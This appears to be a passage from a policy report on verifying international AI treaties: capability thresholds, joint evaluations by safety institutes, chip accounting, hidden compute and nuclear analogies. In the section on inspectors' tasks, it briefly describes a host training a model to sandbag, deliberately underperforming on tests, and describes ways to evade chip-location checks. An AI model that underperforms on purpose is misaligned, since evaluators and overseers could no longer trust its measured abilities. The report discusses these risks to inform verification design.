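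Scher and colleagues propose starting with confidence-building and transparency, then adding stricter limits as political support grows. The United States and China have already discussed notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). Such a system would require them to agree only that something serious had happened, not on what a model might be able to do. It could be a first step of the kind Scher and colleagues propose, although neither government has presented it as a step toward limits on training.

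## Can states verify each other's compliance with a capability threshold?

Rival governments cannot yet verify each other's compliance with a capability threshold. They could probably check a limit on very large training runs if they let inspectors into each other's data centres. To check a capability threshold, they would also have to agree on what a particular model can do.

Verifying compliance with a capability threshold is hard even for domestic regulators, who have legal powers to investigate. The European Commission, for example, can demand documents, test a model and fine a company that lies. A foreign inspector can go only where the host government allows. That government controls the police and the courts, has power over any staff who might report a violation, and may itself be running the hidden project.

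A government may have honest reasons to refuse to let inspectors test a model. Inspectors need a version without safeguards, ideally with permission to retrain it, and anyone with that much access might steal the weights. The tests can also reveal the inspectors' secrets, because a set of questions about new pathogens shows which routes to a weapon their government worries about.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a treaty could presume that a country is breaking the rules if it won't cooperate, as in nuclear non-proliferation. Governments could then no longer use secrecy as an excuse, but few would sign such a treaty unless inspectors could do their work without learning how the models were built.

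### Four things to establish

Suppose two rivals agree to pause work on any model that can complete more than half of a set of hacking tasks. One of them presents Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, and reports a score of 30%. The other side's inspectors would have to establish four things:

| What inspectors must establish | What helps now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The host has declared every relevant model | Visits to known data centres, satellites, spies, whistleblowers | A reliable way to find small hidden clusters of chips |
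| The Heron they tested is the Heron in use | Secure chips that can compare code and weights | Chips that can withstand attack by a state |
| The test drew out Heron's full ability | Retraining and large computing budgets, if the host allows them | A way to rule out better methods |
| The 30% is true | Repeating the test with shared code and records | Computers that both sides trust |

Current technology is most useful for confirming that the model being tested is the one in daily use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes trusted execution environments, protected areas of a chip that run only code both sides have approved and hide each side's data from the other. Inspectors could use them to confirm that the code and weights are the same in both cases. Nvidia already offers a version of this on its chips, but Scher and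 Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a well-resourced state.

A match would also leave gaps. After the inspectors left, the host could give the same Heron better tools or 20 times as many tokens. It could also fine-tune Heron, which would produce a new model that needed a new check.

Drawing out the model's full ability is much harder because the host wants a low score. The host could train Heron to sandbag, or deliberately underperform on tests. Inspectors could recover the hidden ability by retraining the model, but only if the host let them.

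A treaty would also have to rely on low scores, which are much weaker evidence than high ones. Scher and Thiergart warn that because the science of evaluation is at such an early stage, many important properties of a model may remain impossible to verify even if engineers solve the problems of security and identity.

Even a true score of 30% would not show that Heron was safe. Baker and colleagues point out that verifying compliance with a technical rule is separate from working out whether the rule addresses the danger.

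### When friendly governments run the same test

National AI institutes have practised an easier version of this, in which everyone cooperates, through an international network founded in 2024. The network has published three joint exercises. AISI lists ten members, which include the United States, the United Kingdom, the EU, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, but not China.

In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same open model, Llama 3.1 405B. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives their scores, in percent:

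| Test | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K), at first | 89.9 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| School mathematics, after joint debugging | 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD2.0) | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

By sharing their code and reading the transcripts together, the institutes found that their mathematics scores differed because they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and extracted its final answers in different ways. On the reading test, the American team had spent more time on its prompts and asked the model to reason step by step. If a treaty had set a threshold of 80% on that test, the American team would have reported that the model had crossed it and the other two would have disagreed, even though no one had made a mistake.

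The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes a second exercise, led by Singapore, Japan and the UK. The exercise examined whether results change with the language of the test. American and Chinese inspectors would face that question immediately.

The third exercise tested AI agents on tasks involving fraud and private data in nine languages (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, *International Joint Testing Exercise*, full report, January 2026). One agent behaved safely in about 57% of tasks in its best language and 33% in its worst. The testers also used two AI models as judges, which disagreed with human graders in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language.

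In the hacking part of the exercise, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on the same two sets of tasks, varying the prompts, the tools, the token limit and the randomness of the models' answers. Most of these changes made little difference, which is an encouraging sign that two laboratories could get similar results. But the models ran into faults in the test computers on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. Although they could have worked around these faults, and stronger models probably would have, a host that wanted a low score could leave such faults in place and claim they were accidental.

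Later work suggests that agreeing on the scoring rules is not enough. In June 2026, Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, reported a test by the Singaporean and Korean institutes of how agents handle private data in routine office work. The institutes used the same three agents, the same criteria and the same AI judge, but each built its own test software. On the six scenarios that Singapore had written, these are the shares of runs in which an agent made no mistake at all:

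| Agent | Singapore's runs | Korea's runs |
|---|---|---|
| A | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| B | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| C | 23.3% | 26.7% |

The results for A and C nearly match, but those for B differ. Each institute tested B in 60 runs, and if the runs were independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 1 time in 100. B would have crossed a treaty threshold of 50% in Singapore's tests but not in Korea's.

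These institutes were on good terms, tested widely available models and had no reason to want a particular result. They still needed to exchange code and transcripts to explain why their results differed, and rivals would want to keep that material from each other. None of the exercises tested whether models could help with biological weapons, and tests for that may themselves be secret.

Members have since tried to agree on methods beforehand. In December 2025 they renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and refocused it on the science of measurement, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The network's guidance now includes NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). A common method would remove many accidental differences between testers,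 but not deliberate ones.

If the United States and China disagreed about a test result, few other governments could repeat the test to see who was right. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that the institutes leading each of the three exercises also ran the models. Kenya wrote new fraud tasks for the third exercise, but there is no record that it ran a model. The United States did not take part in that exercise.

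### Counting chips instead

Verifying a compute limit avoids much of this trouble. Inspectors have to find the chips and work out what they were used for, but they don't have to elicit a model's full ability or agree on what a score means. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that large training runs need buildings and power that outsiders can detect, and that governments can restrict access to advanced chips. So far, though, governments that use compute thresholds rely on developers' self-reported figures.

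Baker and colleagues divide verification into checking that declared computing follows the rules and checking that no undeclared computing is going on. They consider only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. They describe six kinds of check: security features inside chips, devices that tap the links between chips, sensors that measure signs of computing such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and intelligence work. They hope to make each check strong enough to catch a violation by itself, so that a state that cheated would have to defeat all six.

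**Locating chips.** Inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. The obstacle is political, since the host state has to let them in. Inspectors could instead check roughly where a chip is by timing its replies to signals from servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. This reveals less than a visit, but it relies on a secret key that identifies each chip. If the host extracted the key, a device elsewhere could answer in the chip's place.

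*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes testing such checks on exported chips first. The United States already has a reason to find out whether those chips are where their buyers say they are, and the experience would be useful for a later treaty.

**Accounting for chip time.** A data centre would keep a register of what its chips did. Once inspectors had verified most of the entries, they would work out whether the unverified time was enough for a forbidden training run. Suppose a site has 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. In 30 days the chips run for 7.2 million chip-hours. If the inspectors can account for 95% of that, 360,000 chip-hours remain:

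360,000 × 3,600 × (4 × 10^14) ≈ 5.2 × 10^23 FLOP

This is about half of the 10^24 FLOP at which the treaty drafted by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would ban training. The inspectors could confirm the site's compliance for one month but not for two. If the limit were 10^25 FLOP, they could confirm it for about 19 months. A strict limit therefore requires nearly perfect accounting that covers every site at once, because developers are getting better at spreading one training run across several data centres.

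**Checking what the chips did.** Inspectors could verify an entry in the register by repeating part of the work and comparing the results. They would need the developer's code and data, so they would have to work in a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak. Scher and Thiergart call that "a tall order".

A less intrusive method is to infer the type of computing work from power use and network traffic. Ansari reports that software has recognised AI training this way with 95% accuracy in cooperative settings. Nobody has systematically tested the method against a developer who disguises training as something else.

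*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to collect evidence where a data centre's clusters connect to the outside world. Inspectors would not have to put a device on every chip, but the method works only at data centres they already know about.

Inspectors might also make forbidden training impractical, so they wouldn't need to recognise it. Scher and Thiergart suggest connecting chips in groups (of 128, for example), with fast links inside each group and very slow links between groups. The slow links could carry text to and from users but not the far larger quantities of data that chips exchange during training. This would require physical access, monitoring and only small changes to existing technology, but inspectors would not have to see any code.

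The most precise method would be on-chip metering, which puts a tamper-resistant counter in each chip. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one version of a secure add-on processor in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips. In April 2026 Ansari still classed on-chip metering as needing research. He cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have it.

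Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature. He also worries that chip production may not stay concentrated in a few companies long enough for engineers to develop the mechanisms.

**People.** Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, and intelligence agencies can work without the host's permission. Baker and colleagues consider these methods the most readily available but say nobody knows how well they would work. Much depends on how many people are in on the secret. If each of 500 staff independently had a 0.2% chance of reporting a violation in a given year, the chance that at least one did so would be:

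1 − 0.998^500 ≈ 63%

With 50 staff it would be about 10%. A government would presumably choose its most loyal people and threaten the rest. As AI does more of the research, a secret project will also need fewer people. Also, a government that has evidence from spies often can't show it without exposing the source, so other countries have to take the accusation on trust.

Scher and Thiergart nevertheless think that states could verify many agreements even if they had to do it very soon, because extensive physical access can make up for missing technology. That would take a great deal of political will. Baker and colleagues are more cautious about the technical methods. They expect that a determined state could get around these methods until researchers make substantial progress.

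### The enforcement breaking point

All of these checks get harder as inspectors have to look for smaller amounts of compute. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, define a control's enforcement breaking point as the level of compute at which the control stops working. They look for this point in three tasks: stopping violations in data centres that inspectors already watch, keeping track of new chips, and finding hidden ones.

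They expect the first two tasks to remain possible as the limit falls. If inspectors can't tell what a monitored site is doing, they can have its power cut. New chips are fairly easy to track because few companies make them. The Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines.

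Hidden chips are the weak point. Satellites can usually spot a large data centre by its cooling equipment, but smaller sites look like ordinary buildings:

| Hidden chips (H100 or equivalent) | Power | Cooling equipment visible from outside | Computation in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants, unusual for a building that size | 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
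| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, like those on hospitals and hotels | 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP |

The last column, which uses the same speed per chip as the accounting example, shows roughly where satellites stop being useful. Koopmanschap and Barten put their breaking point at about 10,000 chips, which could perform 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP in a 100-day training run. To break a limit of 10^26 FLOP in that time, a government would need about 29,000 chips, which satellites would probably find. To break a limit of 10^25, it would need about 2,900, which satellites would probably miss, or about 800 if it were willing to wait a year.

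As algorithms improve, training a model with a given ability takes less compute and becomes harder to detect. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10^26 FLOP today and the requirement falls by two-thirds each year. In about a year it would drop below 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and inspectors could no longer count on satellites to find someone training such a model. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a ban at 10^24 FLOP, which is already far below that level. Someone with a thousand hidden chips could break the ban in a month, so their treaty would depend on tracking chips from the factory.

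Tracking new chips misses those that companies have already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them to an owner, but located only 15% of the total in specific buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for. That would be enough for 100 hidden clusters of 10,000 chips each, although nobody has evidence that such clusters exist.

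The figure of 10,000 chips is uncertain. It comes from a single study of satellite images, in which software found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed the four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may be able to do better. But the figure assumes that nobody is trying to hide, and Koopmanschap and Barten say inspectors could not rule out a concealed cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They also leave open how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

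### Disputed nuclear limits

Proposals for AI treaties often borrow from nuclear arms control, where states have long dealt with limits that are hard to measure. The clearest example is the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty's 150-kiloton limit, which the American and Soviet governments argued about for more than a decade.

Each side estimated the size of the other's explosions from the seismic waves they produced. A simplified version of the formula is:

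magnitude = a + 0.75 × log10(yield in kilotons)

The constant a depends on the rock under the test site. Suppose a is 0.3 higher at the Soviet site than at the American one, because the rock there absorbs less of the energy. Anyone who used the American constant would overestimate the yield of Soviet explosions by a factor of 10^(0.3 ÷ 0.75), or about 2.5, so a legal test of 120 kilotons would look like an illegal one of 300. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of probable violations, while many seismologists answered that, given the geology, the Soviet tests were consistent with the limit.

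In 1988 each country invited the other's scientists to measure an explosion at its test site. The two countries agreed on new verification rules, including on-site measurements, and the treaty finally came into force in 1990.

Governments could copy part of this. American and Chinese evaluators could test the same open model, compare their scores and adjust their methods until the scores agreed, as the three institutes did with Llama. But agreement about an open model would not show that a test of a secret model had measured its full ability. An explosion releases all its energy at once, and physicists can calculate roughly how much a country could muffle it by using a large underground cavity, but nobody can calculate how far a test understates a model's ability.

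The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) offers a closer parallel to counting chips. Its inspectors keep accounts of nuclear material, and their seals and cameras are meant to reveal tampering, not prevent it. Ansari thinks this is the right standard for AI hardware, because no chip will resist a determined state forever. The approach works if other countries have time to respond after discovering a broken seal. They might not have that time with AI, since someone who copies a model's weights can run the copy elsewhere within hours.

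The agency has also learned that inspecting only what a country declares helps little. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while the IAEA regularly checked its declared material. The agency later gained wider powers to look for undeclared activity, though only in countries that accept them. It also works mostly in countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, whereas AI inspectors would be asking the leading powers to open up their most valuable technology.

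Nuclear inspectors also have a fixed quantity to look for. For decades, the IAEA has used 8 kilograms of plutonium as the approximate amount from which a country might be able to make a bomb. AI inspectors would have to keep lowering their equivalent figure as algorithms improved.
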